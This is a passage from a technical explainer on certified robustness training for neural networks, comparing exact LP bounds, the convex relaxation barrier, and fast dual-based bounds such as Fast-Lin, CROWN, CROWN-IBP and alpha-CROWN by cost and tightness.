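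Convolutional networks have many more neurons. One of the smaller networks that Salman and colleagues tested has two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. If each convolution halves the height and width of an MNIST image, the network has 1,668 neurons beyond the first layer. It then needs 3,345 programs per image, or about 200 million per pass, and each program is much larger than in the previous example.

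### Memory

An OptNet-style layer reuses the KKT matrix, or its factors, in the backward pass. The matrix has one row per variable, equation and inequality. A dense matrix of order 10,000 has 100 million entries and takes 0.8 GB in double precision, so 128 of them take about 102 GB. An MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of about 640 neurons each produces a matrix of this order if every neuron is unstable.

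The network with layers of 100 neurons is easier to handle. Each final program has 1,184 variables, 200 equations and up to 2,168 inequalities, of which 1,568 limit the 784 pixels and 600 are sides of triangles. Its KKT matrix has order 3,552 and takes 0.1 GB. But each image needs a final program for each of its nine rival classes, so for a batch of 128 images the final programs alone take 116 GB. Dense matrices for all 26,752 programs in the batch would take about 1.9 TB.

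Only about 185,000 of the matrix's 12.6 million entries are non-zero, and nearly all of them are network weights, each appearing once in the constraint matrix and once in its transpose. Storing just the non-zero entries and their positions takes about 2 MB instead of 100 MB. Factorising a sparse matrix turns some zeros into non-zeros, and the number depends on the order of elimination. Here an interior-point solver can eliminate the inequalities and the pixels first, which leaves 600 unknowns.

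Canonicalisation, the translation of a written problem into the solver's standard form, adds little time to each training step but uses memory. A single cvxpylayers template for all images stores triangle constraints even for stable neurons. Building a separate constraint matrix for each program in a batch also duplicates the weights, which are the same for every program. The copies take about 1.1 MB per final program, or 1.3 GB for the batch.

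qpth keeps the factors from the forward pass, which saves time but takes memory. Its dense matrix, with one row per inequality, would take 38 MB for each program here, or 43 GB for the batch's 1,152 final programs. The original cvxpylayers kept no factors, so it didn't need this memory.

Training on the optimal value avoids nearly all of this overhead. It needs no adjoint solve, so the solver can discard its matrix and factors as soon as it finishes a program. The backward pass needs only the solution and the dual variables, which for the final program are 3,552 numbers, or 28 KB. The solutions of all 26,752 programs in the batch take about 0.64 GB. The solver still needs working memory for the programs it is currently solving, and the solving time doesn't change.

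*Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* argues that solving a program for every neuron is usually impractical, and that differentiating through the programs is "even more expensive". The first claim is sound, but a loss built from the bounds needs only the gradient of each program's optimal value.

### How long one program takes

The assumed 5 milliseconds is realistic only for very small networks. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) timed the commercial solver Gurobi on a single processor core. For each image, they searched in at most 15 steps for the largest radius a method could certify against one target class. On a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, solving the final LP at each step took 20.8 seconds per image, or more than a second per LP. Their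 own closed-form bound, Fast-Lin, took 0.156 seconds per image. With a second hidden layer of the same width, the LPs took 52.7 seconds and Fast-Lin took 1.12 seconds.

Weng and colleagues also tried solving linear programs for the hidden neurons. This took 1.7 to 7.3 seconds per image with 20 neurons per layer, and they called it infeasible with 1,024. Bounding a neuron in the second hidden layer is the same kind of problem as bounding the output of the network with one hidden layer. Each search step would require solving 2,048 such problems, so one image would take roughly 12 hours at the speed measured above.

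Fast-Lin needed much less computation than the linear programs, yet the radii it certified were only 3% to 10% smaller. On the smallest networks, Weng and colleagues could also find the true radius with the exact solver Reluplex. The table gives averages over 100 MNIST images, with a random target class, for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons.

| Method | Radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
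| Fast-Lin | 0.0229 | 0.006 s |
| LP for the output only | 0.0241 | 0.29 s |
| LPs for every neuron | 0.0246 | 7.2 s |
| Reluplex (exact) | 0.0682 | 11.6 hours |

Solving every linear program exactly closed less than 4% of the gap between Fast-Lin's radius and the true radius. Exact solving matters more when perturbations are limited by Euclidean length, which turns the linear programs into quadratically constrained ones. For these perturbations, Fast-Lin's radius on the small networks was 31% to 34% below the largest radius that the relaxation could certify.

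### LP-ALL, LP-LAST and LP-GREEDY

Salman and colleagues ran the largest test of exact LP bounds. They compared three procedures that differ only in where they call a solver:

- **LP-GREEDY** never calls one. It uses Wong and Kolter's dual bound for both the pre-activation bounds and the final margin.
- **LP-LAST** takes its pre-activation bounds from LP-GREEDY and solves only the final program for each rival class.
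- **LP-ALL** solves linear programs for the pre-activation bounds, layer by layer, and then for the margins. It gives the tightest bound that the triangle relaxation allows.

The programs within a layer don't depend on one another, so the team spread them over 1,000 machines with two virtual processors each. (*Improving the Tightness* gives the figure as 10,000 processor cores, which doesn't match the original account.) They wrote the programs in CVXPY and solved them with ECOS, the fastest open-source solver they found. The experiments took around 100 million jobs and more than 22 CPU-years, or about 7 seconds per job. Training the small example network on LP-ALL would require solving 100 million programs in eight passes over MNIST.

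A careful implementation could be faster. Linear programs for robustly trained networks took longer to solve than those for ordinary networks, although exact solvers are usually faster on robustly trained networks. Salman and colleagues suggest that this may be because their code didn't exploit stable neurons.

### Certified error on MNIST

The table shows their error rates on the MNIST test set, in per cent. The last two columns give the certified error, which is 100 minus the certified accuracy. The exact solver had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the table gives a range. All the networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons except one, which has a single hidden layer of 500.

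| Training | Radius | Standard error | PGD | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05 | 10.06 | 10.16–13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05 | 20.37 | 20.43–48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05 | 53.37 | 53.37–94.04 | 97.95 | 99.39 |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53 | 4.17 | 4.18–5.78 | 10.04 | 13.40 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62 | 6.06 | 6.11–11.38 | 23.29 | 33.09 |
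| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33 | 15.86 | 16.25–34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Adversarial (one layer of 500) | 0.1 | 4.18 | 11.51 | 14.36–30.81 | 60.14 | 67.50 |
| Dual LP | 0.1 | 4.09 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |
| Dual LP | 0.2 | 15.72 | 33.85 | 36.33 | 37.50 | 41.67 |
| Dual LP | 0.3 | 39.22 | 57.29 | 59.85 | 60.17 | 66.85 |
| Dual LP | 0.4 | 67.97 | 81.85 | 83.17 | 83.62 | 87.89 |

At a radius of 0.1, LP-ALL lowers the certified error of the adversarially trained two-layer network to 61.59%, from 71.34% with LP-GREEDY. The true error is at most 34.37%. Depending on its exact value, LP-ALL removes only 18% to 26% of the gap between LP-GREEDY's bound and the true error.

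On the networks trained with Wong and Kolter's dual bound, the improvement from LP-ALL depends on the radius. At 0.1, it lowers the certified error only from 18.32% to 17.24%, which removes 28% of the excess over the true 14.45%. At the three larger radii it removes 78%, 95% and 90% of the excess, and at 0.3 it comes within a third of a percentage point of the true error. Salman and colleagues give this little weight because the error on clean digits is also very high at those radii, and a network that misclassifies 39% of them is of little use. Still, the relaxation can be nearly exact on some trained networks even where the greedy bound isn't.

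For the network with a single hidden layer, the pre-activation bounds are exact without any solver, so LP-ALL and LP-LAST are the same. The improvement from 67.50% to 60.14% therefore comes from the final linear programs alone, and there are only nine of these per image.

### Certified radius and depth

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius each procedure could certify on ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The table gives some of the MNIST averages, in thousandths of the brightness range. The last column gives the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example.

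| Network and training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100, ordinary | 14.2 | 15.1 | 15.8 | 28.1 |
| Nine layers of 100, ordinary | 11.4 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 31.4 |
| Nine layers of 500, adversarial | 20.8 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 129.5 |
| Small convolutional, ordinary | 15.0 | 16.3 | 18.9 | 52.7 |
| Small convolutional, dual LP | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 |

Across all the trained networks, LP-ALL certified average radii 5% to 43% larger than LP-GREEDY on MNIST and 8% to 22% larger on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the radius PGD found was up to five times larger than LP-ALL's, though part of that gap may be because PGD missed closer adversarial examples.

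Solving linear programs for the hidden layers helps most in deep networks, where loose bounds in early layers loosen the bounds in every later layer. Going from LP-LAST to LP-ALL increases the radius by 5% in a network with two layers of 100 neurons and by 30% in one with nine layers of 500. LP-ALL solves 8,009 programs per image for the deeper network, compared with 209 for the smaller one.

The small differences in this table are unreliable. To save time, the searches with LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a resolution of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius. In the last row, both results are exactly 5% above LP-GREEDY, probably because the search was too coarse to separate them, and LP-ALL may be somewhat tighter than it appears.

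### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues call the LP-ALL bound a convex relaxation barrier because no method that relaxes each activation function separately can give a tighter bound. This limit applies to IBP, Fast-Lin, Wong and Kolter's bound and several others, which all either solve the same relaxation less exactly or use a looser one.

Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the original non-convex problem has the same value as the relaxation, so taking the dual directly does not avoid the barrier. The multipliers separate the problem into one small minimisation per neuron, each of a linear function over the graph of ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull, and the convex hull of the graph is the triangle used in the relaxation.

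Methods that treat several neurons together can give tighter bounds than the barrier allows. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, rewrite $a = \text{ReLU}(z)$ as the equivalent constraints $a \ge 0$, $a \ge z$ and $a(a - z) = 0$. They then replace the products of variables with entries of a positive semidefinite matrix, which links the neurons to each other. This relaxation is looser than the triangle for a single ReLU but can be tighter for several. They prove that, for networks with random weights, the gap between the two relaxations grows with the square root of the dimension.

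They illustrate the difference with two neurons, $a_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $a_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, where both inputs lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The largest true value of $a_1 + a_2$ is $2\epsilon$. In the LP each neuron obeys $a \le (z + 2\epsilon)/2$, so the sum can reach $x_1 + 2\epsilon$, which is at most $3\epsilon$. The semidefinite relaxation represents each quantity by a vector, whose component along a fixed direction is the quantity's value. The ReLU constraints then limit the sum to

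$$x_1 + \tfrac12\big(\|\vec{x}_1 + \vec{x}_2\| + \|\vec{x}_1 - \vec{x}_2\|\big) \;\le\; \epsilon + \sqrt2\,\epsilon \approx 2.41\,\epsilon,$$

because neither input vector is longer than $\epsilon$ and the parallelogram law then limits the two lengths to a total of $2\sqrt2\,\epsilon$. This removes more than half of the LP's error. The drawback is the size of the program. With 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons, the matrix has more than 826,000 distinct entries, so training on this bound would be harder still.

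### What current verifiers do

Leading verifiers combine branch and bound with fast approximate bounds and rarely solve the full LP. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) describe a component of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2025 international verification competition. They consider linear programs too computationally demanding for updating hidden-layer bounds during the search. They report that existing implementations compute these bounds once at the start and then optimise only the final layer, much as LP-LAST does.

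Zhou and colleagues' own method tightens hidden-layer bounds with small linear programs that minimise an affine function over a box with a few extra constraints. With one extra constraint, the dual has a single multiplier, and the method finds the exact optimum by sorting the points where the dual function changes slope. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time, and every intermediate result is still a valid bound. A round takes 0.0028 seconds on a GPU. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, more than 880 times as long, even when they stopped it after ten simplex iterations. The two methods had similar average errors (0.00085 and 0.0007). These programs are much simpler than the triangle LP, so the speedup may not hold for it.

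Exact linear programs are still used in some settings. *Fit-LRP* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) verifies control systems whose input regions are unions of polytopes. It uses fast methods to get an affine bound on the network's output, then solves a few small linear programs to find that bound's extreme value over the region. This reduced branching by a factor of 47 on its hardest region. It would not help an image classifier, whose input region is a box, because the extreme value of an affine function over a box has a closed form.

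Yarbrough and colleagues don't tighten the hidden-layer bounds because, citing Salman and colleagues, they say that doing so "quickly yields diminishing returns". The 30% gain for the nine-layer network suggests that this claim is more accurate for shallow networks than for deep ones.

### Why the barrier need not limit training

The barrier limits how well a method can verify a given network, but training can change the network. Salman and colleagues note that a training method might produce networks on which the relaxation is accurate. They cite IBP, which had achieved state-of-the-art certified accuracy when carefully tuned, even though its bounds are usually loose.

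Salman and colleagues' own results support this. For two layers of 100 neurons at a radius of 0.1, replacing LP-GREEDY with LP-ALL lowered the certified error of the adversarially trained network by about 10 percentage points. Training on the dual bound instead lowered the LP-GREEDY error by 53 points, from 71.34% to 18.32%, while the standard error rose by less than one point. They still expected tighter estimates to improve results in all cases, but they did not train any network on LP-ALL, so their experiments can't show whether that holds for training.

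## How did certified training avoid solving linear programs?

Wong and Kolter replaced the solver with a formula for a feasible set of dual variables, which is enough for a valid bound. Evaluating the formula amounts to one backward pass through a slightly modified network. Most later methods kept this idea but changed either the choice of dual variables or the source of the pre-activation bounds.

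### The dual network

The bound comes from working backwards from the output and replacing each layer with a linear lower bound. The margin starts as $c^\top a^{(K-1)}$ plus a constant, where $c$ is the correct class's last-layer weights minus the rival's. The coefficients on the activations $a^{(k)}$ are $\hat g^{(k)}$ and those on the pre-activations $z^{(k)}$ are $g^{(k)}$, so $\hat g^{(K-1)} = c$.

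A stable neuron needs no approximation. For an unstable neuron with a negative coefficient, a large output lowers the margin, so we need an upper limit on the output. The sloping side of the triangle provides one: $a \le \sigma(z - l)$ with $\sigma = u/(u-l)$. If the coefficient is positive, we need a lower limit instead. The two lower sides, $a \ge 0$ and $a \ge z$, together imply $a \ge \alpha z$ for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The recursion is therefore

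$$
g_i^{(k)} = \begin{cases} \hat g_i^{(k)} & \text{always on} \\ 0 & \text{always off} \\ \sigma_i\, \hat g_i^{(k)} & \text{unstable, } \hat g_i^{(k)} < 0 \\ \alpha_i\, \hat g_i^{(k)} & \text{unstable, } \hat g_i^{(k)} \ge 0 \end{cases}
\qquad\qquad \hat g^{(k-1)} = W^{(k)\top} g^{(k)}.
$$

At the input, the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, which costs $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Adding up the constants gives the bound

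$$
J = b^{(K)}_y - b^{(K)}_j + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} b^{(k)\top} g^{(k)} + x^\top \hat g^{(0)} - \epsilon\,\|\hat g^{(0)}\|_1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\; \sum_{i \text{ unstable}} l_i^{(k)} \min\big(g_i^{(k)}, 0\big).
$$

If every neuron is stable, the recursion is ordinary backpropagation and $g$ is the gradient of the margin. Wong and Kolter call the modified version a dual network because its values are dual variables of the LP. Up to sign, $g$ holds the multipliers on the equations $z = Wa + b$. A negative $\hat g_i$ gives the multiplier on the sloping side, while a positive one splits into two multipliers, $\alpha_i \hat g_i$ on the side $a \ge z$ and $(1-\alpha_i)\hat g_i$ on the side $a \ge 0$. Every choice of slopes is therefore dual feasible, and Wong and Kolter show that maximising $J$ over the slopes is the dual of the LP.

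They skip this maximisation and set $\alpha_i = \sigma_i$. Each unstable neuron then multiplies its coefficient by $\sigma_i$, whatever the coefficient's sign, so the whole backward pass is linear.

In the example network, the margin is $9 - \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2)$, so both coefficients are −1 and the choice of $\alpha$ doesn't matter. With $\sigma = \tfrac12$, both entries of $g$ are −½, and multiplying by the weights gives $\hat g^{(0)} = (-2, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. The last sum in $J$ is 5 and the input term is 3, so one backward pass gives a bound of 9 − 5 − 3 = 1, which is the exact LP bound.

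### Bounding the hidden layers

The formula for $J$ uses the pre-activation bounds $l$ and $u$. But the same recursion can bound any linear function of a layer, including a single pre-activation, so it can also supply these bounds, one layer at a time:

1. Compute $l^{(1)}$ and $u^{(1)}$ by interval arithmetic, which is exact for the first layer.
2. Build the diagonal matrix $D^{(1)}$, with a 0 for each neuron that is always off, a 1 for each that is always on and $\sigma_i$ for each unstable one.
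3. For the next layer $k$, form the products $A^{(k,j)} = W^{(k)} D^{(k-1)} W^{(k-1)} \cdots W^{(j+1)} D^{(j)}$ for each earlier layer $j$, and $A^{(k,0)} = W^{(k)} D^{(k-1)} \cdots D^{(1)} W^{(1)}$ for the input.
4. Compute $l^{(k)}$ and $u^{(k)}$ from the formulas below, build $D^{(k)}$, and return to step 3 until only the margins remain.

With $\psi^{(k)} = A^{(k,0)} x + b^{(k)} + \sum_{j<k} A^{(k,j)} b^{(j)}$, the bounds for neuron $i$ are

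$$
\begin{aligned}
l_i^{(k)} &= \psi_i^{(k)} - \epsilon \sum_p \big|A^{(k,0)}_{ip}\big| - \sum_{j<k}\; \sum_{q \text{ unstable}} l_q^{(j)} \min\big(A^{(k,j)}_{iq}, 0\big), \\
u_i^{(k)} &= \psi_i^{(k)} + \epsilon \sum_p \big|A^{(k,0)}_{ip}\big| - \sum_{j<k}\; \sum_{q \text{ unstable}} l_q^{(j)} \max\big(A^{(k,j)}_{iq}, 0\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

These formulas contain only matrix products, absolute values, minima, maxima and the division in $\sigma$, so ordinary automatic differentiation gives the full gradient. This includes the weights' effect through $l$ and $u$, which Tsay's proxy leaves out. In the example, the gradient for the weights of $z_1$ is (−1, −1, 0), the same as the LP gives. In general the fixed slopes are not optimal, so training follows the exact gradient of a looser bound.

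### What the first version achieved

Wong and Kolter trained a convolutional network with 4,804 hidden neurons to a certified accuracy of 94.18% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Their abstract gives the corresponding certified error, 5.82%, as "less than 5.8%". Some runs failed to converge when they trained at the full radius from the start, but they solved this by starting at 0.05 and raising the radius over the first half of training.

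Training also made the bound tighter. On the HAR activity data, Wong and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons at five radii from 0.05 to 1. Its certified error was at most 0.6 percentage points above its error under a simple one-step attack. At the larger radii, this small gap is weak evidence of practical value, because the network misclassified nearly half or more of the clean inputs.

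The method's main weakness was the sum of absolute values in $A^{(k,0)}$. Computing it requires the matrix itself, which takes one pass through the network for each of the 784 pixels. The last terms take another pass for each unstable neuron. Training took about five hours for 100 epochs on one GPU, and Wong and Kolter estimated that the method needed two to three orders of magnitude more computation than ordinary training.

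### Random projections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, estimated these sums without building the matrix by using random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If $R$ is a column of independent standard Cauchy numbers, then $v^\top R$ is also Cauchy, and the median of its absolute value is $\|v\|_1$. They therefore passed $r$ random columns through the network to obtain $A^{(k,0)}R$, and took the median absolute value in each row as an estimate of that row's sum. They estimated the unstable-neuron terms the same way, since $\min(v,0) = (v - |v|)/2$.

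The number of passes then depends on $r$ and the number of layers, not on the number of pixels or neurons. Wong and colleagues used $r = 50$ in most experiments. The backward pass also takes less memory because the gradient flows only through the median entries. The estimate can be too optimistic, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed bound. At test time they computed the bound exactly, which takes less memory than it would in training because there are no gradients to store.

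On the small MNIST network, an epoch took 74 seconds, compared with about three minutes for the original method on a different GPU. More importantly, much larger networks could be trained. Wong and colleagues extended the dual network to skip connections and trained a residual network with 107,496 hidden neurons on CIFAR-10, at 28 minutes per epoch. At a radius of 2/255, two steps on the usual brightness scale, its certified error was 46.1%, compared with a previous best of 80%.

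Projection made the trained networks somewhat worse. On MNIST, at a perturbation radius of 0.1, the small network's certified error was 4.99% with projections and 4.48% without. Zhu and colleagues later trained the same network at a radius of 0.3 in *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, and its certified error was 42.7% with projections and 31.25% without.

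Wong and colleagues also trained cascades, in which each network handles only the examples that the earlier ones couldn't certify. The best cascades lowered the certified error to 3.13% on MNIST at 0.1 and 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But the standard error rose from 1.37% to 3.13% on MNIST and from 31.7% to 35.9% on CIFAR-10.

### Learning the dual variables

Another approach is to let training find the dual variables. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, did this with a semidefinite bound for networks with one hidden layer. A perturbation can lower the margin by at most $\epsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient within the box. The gradient depends on which ReLUs are on, so they replaced each ReLU's derivative with a free number between 0 and 1. Finding the largest norm is then a quadratic problem similar to the NP-hard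 problem of cutting a graph into two parts with as many edges as possible between them. The standard semidefinite relaxation of that problem gives

$$m_j(x') \;\ge\; m_j(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{4} \max_{P \succeq 0,\; \text{diag}(P) \le 1} \langle M_j, P \rangle,$$

where the matrix $M_j$ contains only weights. Because the maximum doesn't depend on the input, one semidefinite program per pair of classes covers the whole data set. Even so, each program took about 10 minutes to solve, far too long for a training step. Its dual avoids the problem:

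$$\max_{P \succeq 0,\; \text{diag}(P) \le 1} \langle M_j, P \rangle = \min_q \; D\, \lambda^+_{\max}\big(M_j - \text{diag}(q)\big) + \sum_i \max(q_i, 0).$$

Here $D$ is the order of the matrix and $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, or zero if all are negative. Any vector $q$ gives a valid bound, so Raghunathan and colleagues treated $q$ as a trainable parameter and updated it together with the weights. A gradient step needs only the top eigenvector of each matrix. To reduce the work further, they used nine of the 45 class pairs at each step. The values of $q$ at the end of training gave almost the same certificates as solving the programs exactly.

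A network with 500 hidden neurons had a certified error of 35% on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.1. Wong and Kolter supplied a network with the same architecture trained on their dual bound, and Raghunathan and colleagues tested both bounds on both networks.

| Network trained on | PGD error | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, Wong and Kolter's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
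| Wong and Kolter's bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each bound was almost useless on the network trained with the other. Training therefore makes a network easy to certify with one particular bound, not with bounds in general. The later semidefinite relaxation described in the previous section depends less on training. Raghunathan and colleagues used it to certify three networks that had not been trained with it. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) proves that, for a restricted form of the attack problem, this later relaxation is exact with one hidden layer under mild assumptions, and explains why it is usually loose with several.

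For deeper networks, the best dual variables differ from one input to the next, so a single trainable vector isn't enough. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) introduced a second network, the verifier, that predicts the dual variables from the classifier's activations and the correct label. This requires a dual without constraints, since a neural network's output would rarely satisfy them exactly. In this dual, the variables are multipliers on the equations linking the layers, and each neuron is kept within limits computed by interval arithmetic. For any multipliers, the remaining problem splits into small pieces with closed-form solutions, so every prediction gives a valid bound. Gradient descent trains the verifier to tighten the bound and the classifier to raise it.

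On MNIST at 0.1, the certified error fell to 4.44%. Training took 20 minutes and matched Wong and Kolter's result after six. Dvijotham and colleagues estimate a speedup of about 25 times after allowing for a faster GPU. They say Wong and Kolter's method still solves an optimisation problem for each example, but it doesn't when the slopes are fixed.

The learned dual variables account for less than half of the improvement over 5.82%. A verifier that always predicts zero for them, which reduces the method to simple interval bounds, achieved 5.00%.

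### CROWN and the choice of slope

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which chooses the slope $\alpha$ of the lower line separately for each neuron. It sets $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between that line and the ReLU. Fast-Lin, which gives the same bound as Wong and Kolter's method, is the special case $\alpha = \sigma$. CROWN also handles other activation functions, such as tanh and the sigmoid, by bounding each between two lines.

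On networks with four to seven layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN certified radii 19% to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did. It took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long, although the figure in the paper's text is less than twice. The extra time matters more in training. In CROWN, the slope depends on the sign of the coefficient, so different output neurons need different matrices $D$, and the pass is no longer linear. The random projections above rely on that linearity, so they don't work with CROWN.

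Minimising the area doesn't always give the better bound. Changing the margin in the example network to $6 + \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2)$ makes the first coefficient positive, so the bound depends on $\alpha$ for $z_1$. The bound equals $1 - \alpha$ for $\alpha$ up to ½ and $3 - 5\alpha$ above that.

| Method | $\alpha$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 1 | −2 |
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin | ½ | 0.5 |
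| Best slope (LP bound) | 0 | 1 |
| IBP | – | 1 |
| True minimum | – | 1 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the relaxed output of the first neuron can fall to −5, although a ReLU's output is never negative. IBP includes this lower limit of zero, and its bound is exact here. So a fixed-slope bound can be looser than IBP, unlike the LP bound, which includes every constraint that IBP uses.

Real networks show the same effect. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained an MNIST network with IBP at a radius of 0.3 and measured a certified error of 10.68% with IBP, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's bound. We can therefore safely call a linear relaxation "tighter than IBP" only if its slopes have been optimised.

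### CROWN-IBP and loss fusion

These methods use most of their computation to bound the hidden neurons. CROWN-IBP, proposed by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, takes those bounds from IBP and runs CROWN's backward pass only for the margins. A ten-class problem then needs nine backward passes per image, however many hidden neurons there are. CROWN is also no longer slower than Fast-Lin, because the hidden bounds are already known.

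The training loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on each margin:

$$\underline m_j = (1-\beta)\,\underline m_j^{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline m_j^{\text{CROWN-IBP}}, \qquad 0 \le \beta \le 1.$$

An average of the CROWN-IBP and IBP lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so training can combine them. It starts with the CROWN-IBP bound, because IBP bounds are very loose at first and can make training unstable, and ends with IBP alone. On a small MNIST network, Wong and colleagues' projection method took eight times as long and used four times as much memory as this method.

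At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, the certified error was 7.02%, compared with 8.55% for IBP training. On CIFAR-10, it was 46.03% at a radius of 2/255, compared with 55.88% for IBP training. At 8/255, it was 66.94%. These results come from networks certified with IBP.

The number of backward passes still grows with the number of classes. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020), which introduced the auto_LiRPA software, removes this dependence with a technique called loss fusion. The cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of $S = 1 + \sum_j e^{-m_j}$. Loss fusion treats $S$ as one more layer of the network and bounds it directly, instead of bounding each margin and then computing the loss. Because $S$ is a single number, one backward pass is enough.

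To see how this works, suppose that $m_j$ lies between $p_j$ and $q_j$. The function $e^{-m}$ is convex, so it lies below the straight line joining its values at the two ends:

$$e^{-m_j} \le e^{-p_j} - \frac{e^{-p_j} - e^{-q_j}}{q_j - p_j}\,(m_j - p_j).$$

Summing over the rival classes leaves one weighted combination of margins, which the backward pass bounds as a whole. This bound can be quicker to compute, and it can also be tighter because the same perturbation must apply to all the margins. For example, let the margins be $2 + t$ and $2 - t$, with $t$ between −1 and 1. Each can fall to 1, but not both at once. Bounding them separately gives an upper bound of 0.55 on the loss, while loss fusion gives 0.35, the true maximum.

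### α-CROWN: gradient ascent on the dual

Fixed slopes make bounds faster to compute but looser. α-CROWN, part of the α,β-CROWN verifier, recovers the tightness by optimising the slopes. It starts from CROWN's slopes, computes $J$, differentiates it with respect to every $\alpha_i$, takes a gradient step to increase $J$, and clips the slopes to [0, 1]. Since $J$ is the objective of the LP's dual, this is gradient ascent on that dual. Every iteration gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time. In the modified example, the bound rises as $\alpha$ falls, so ascent reduces the slope from 1 to 0 and raises the bound from −2 to 1.

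For fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give exactly the LP bound. With several hidden layers, however, the slopes multiply one another, so $J$ is not concave in them and gradient ascent may stop short of the optimum. The equivalence also assumes that $l$ and $u$ are no tighter than the relaxation of the earlier layers implies. If they are tighter, as can happen when a verifier splits the problem into cases, the constraints $z \ge l$ and $z \le u$ can make the LP bound tighter than any choice of slopes can.

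α-CROWN can also optimise the slopes behind the pre-activation bounds, and it can then beat an LP that holds those bounds fixed. To see this, add a second hidden layer to the example with one neuron, $z = \text{ReLU}(z_1) - \text{ReLU}(z_2)$, and let the margin be $6 - \text{ReLU}(z)$. The true range of $z$ is −5 to 5, but Wong and Kolter's slopes give −5.5 to 5.5.

| Hidden bounds for $z$ | Final bound | Margin |
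|---|---|---|
| Fixed slopes, ±5.5 | Fixed slopes | 0.5 |
| Fixed slopes, ±5.5 | Exact LP | 0.75 |
| Optimised slopes, ±5 | Optimised slopes | 1 |

Even a perfect solver can't prove a lower bound above 0.75 with the wider range, because the triangle for $z$ is too tall. Optimising all the slopes together gives 1, the true minimum. This doesn't break the convex relaxation barrier, because LP-ALL, which solves a program for every hidden bound, would also find the range ±5 and return 1. Each set of slopes is only a feasible solution to the dual of a program that LP-ALL solves exactly, so joint optimisation can match LP-ALL but never beat it.

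With α-CROWN, training can use the LP bound without a general solver. At the optimal slopes, the envelope theorem applies, so the backward pass can treat the slopes as constants and still obtain the gradient of the LP's optimal value, though it must differentiate through $l$ and $u$. But 20 ascent steps take at least 20 times as long as evaluating the bound once, and training would repeat them for every image at every update.

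### Cost and tightness compared

The table lists the work each method needs for one training image and how its bound compares with the LP bound. The LP bound is computed from the same pre-activation bounds that the method uses.

| Method | Work per image | Tightness |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | About two forward passes | At most the LP bound |
| Wong and Kolter, Fast-Lin | One pass per pixel and per unstable neuron | At most the LP bound; can be looser than IBP |
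| Random projections | About 50 passes per layer | An estimate of Wong and Kolter's bound, with no guarantee |
| Learned dual variables | Interval bounds plus a pass through the verifier network | At most the LP bound |
| CROWN | 1.7 to 2.3 times the time of Fast-Lin | Usually tighter than Fast-Lin; can be looser than IBP |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP plus one backward pass per rival class | Usually looser than CROWN, because its hidden bounds are wider |
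| Loss fusion | One backward pass for all classes, plus the hidden bounds | Bounds the loss directly; can be tighter than separate margins |
| α-CROWN | One evaluation of the bound and its gradient per ascent step | Can reach the LP bound, and LP-ALL if it also optimises the hidden bounds |
| Semidefinite bound (2018) | One top eigenvector per class pair, shared by all images | Neither always tighter nor always looser than the LP; one hidden layer only |
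| LP-ALL | Up to two linear programs per hidden neuron after the first layer, plus one per rival class | The convex relaxation barrier |

### Making the network suit the bound

Zhu and colleagues thought that solving LPs during training, or differentiating through them, would take too much computation, so they kept the fast bound and changed the network instead. Their two penalties push the network towards weights for which that bound is already tight.

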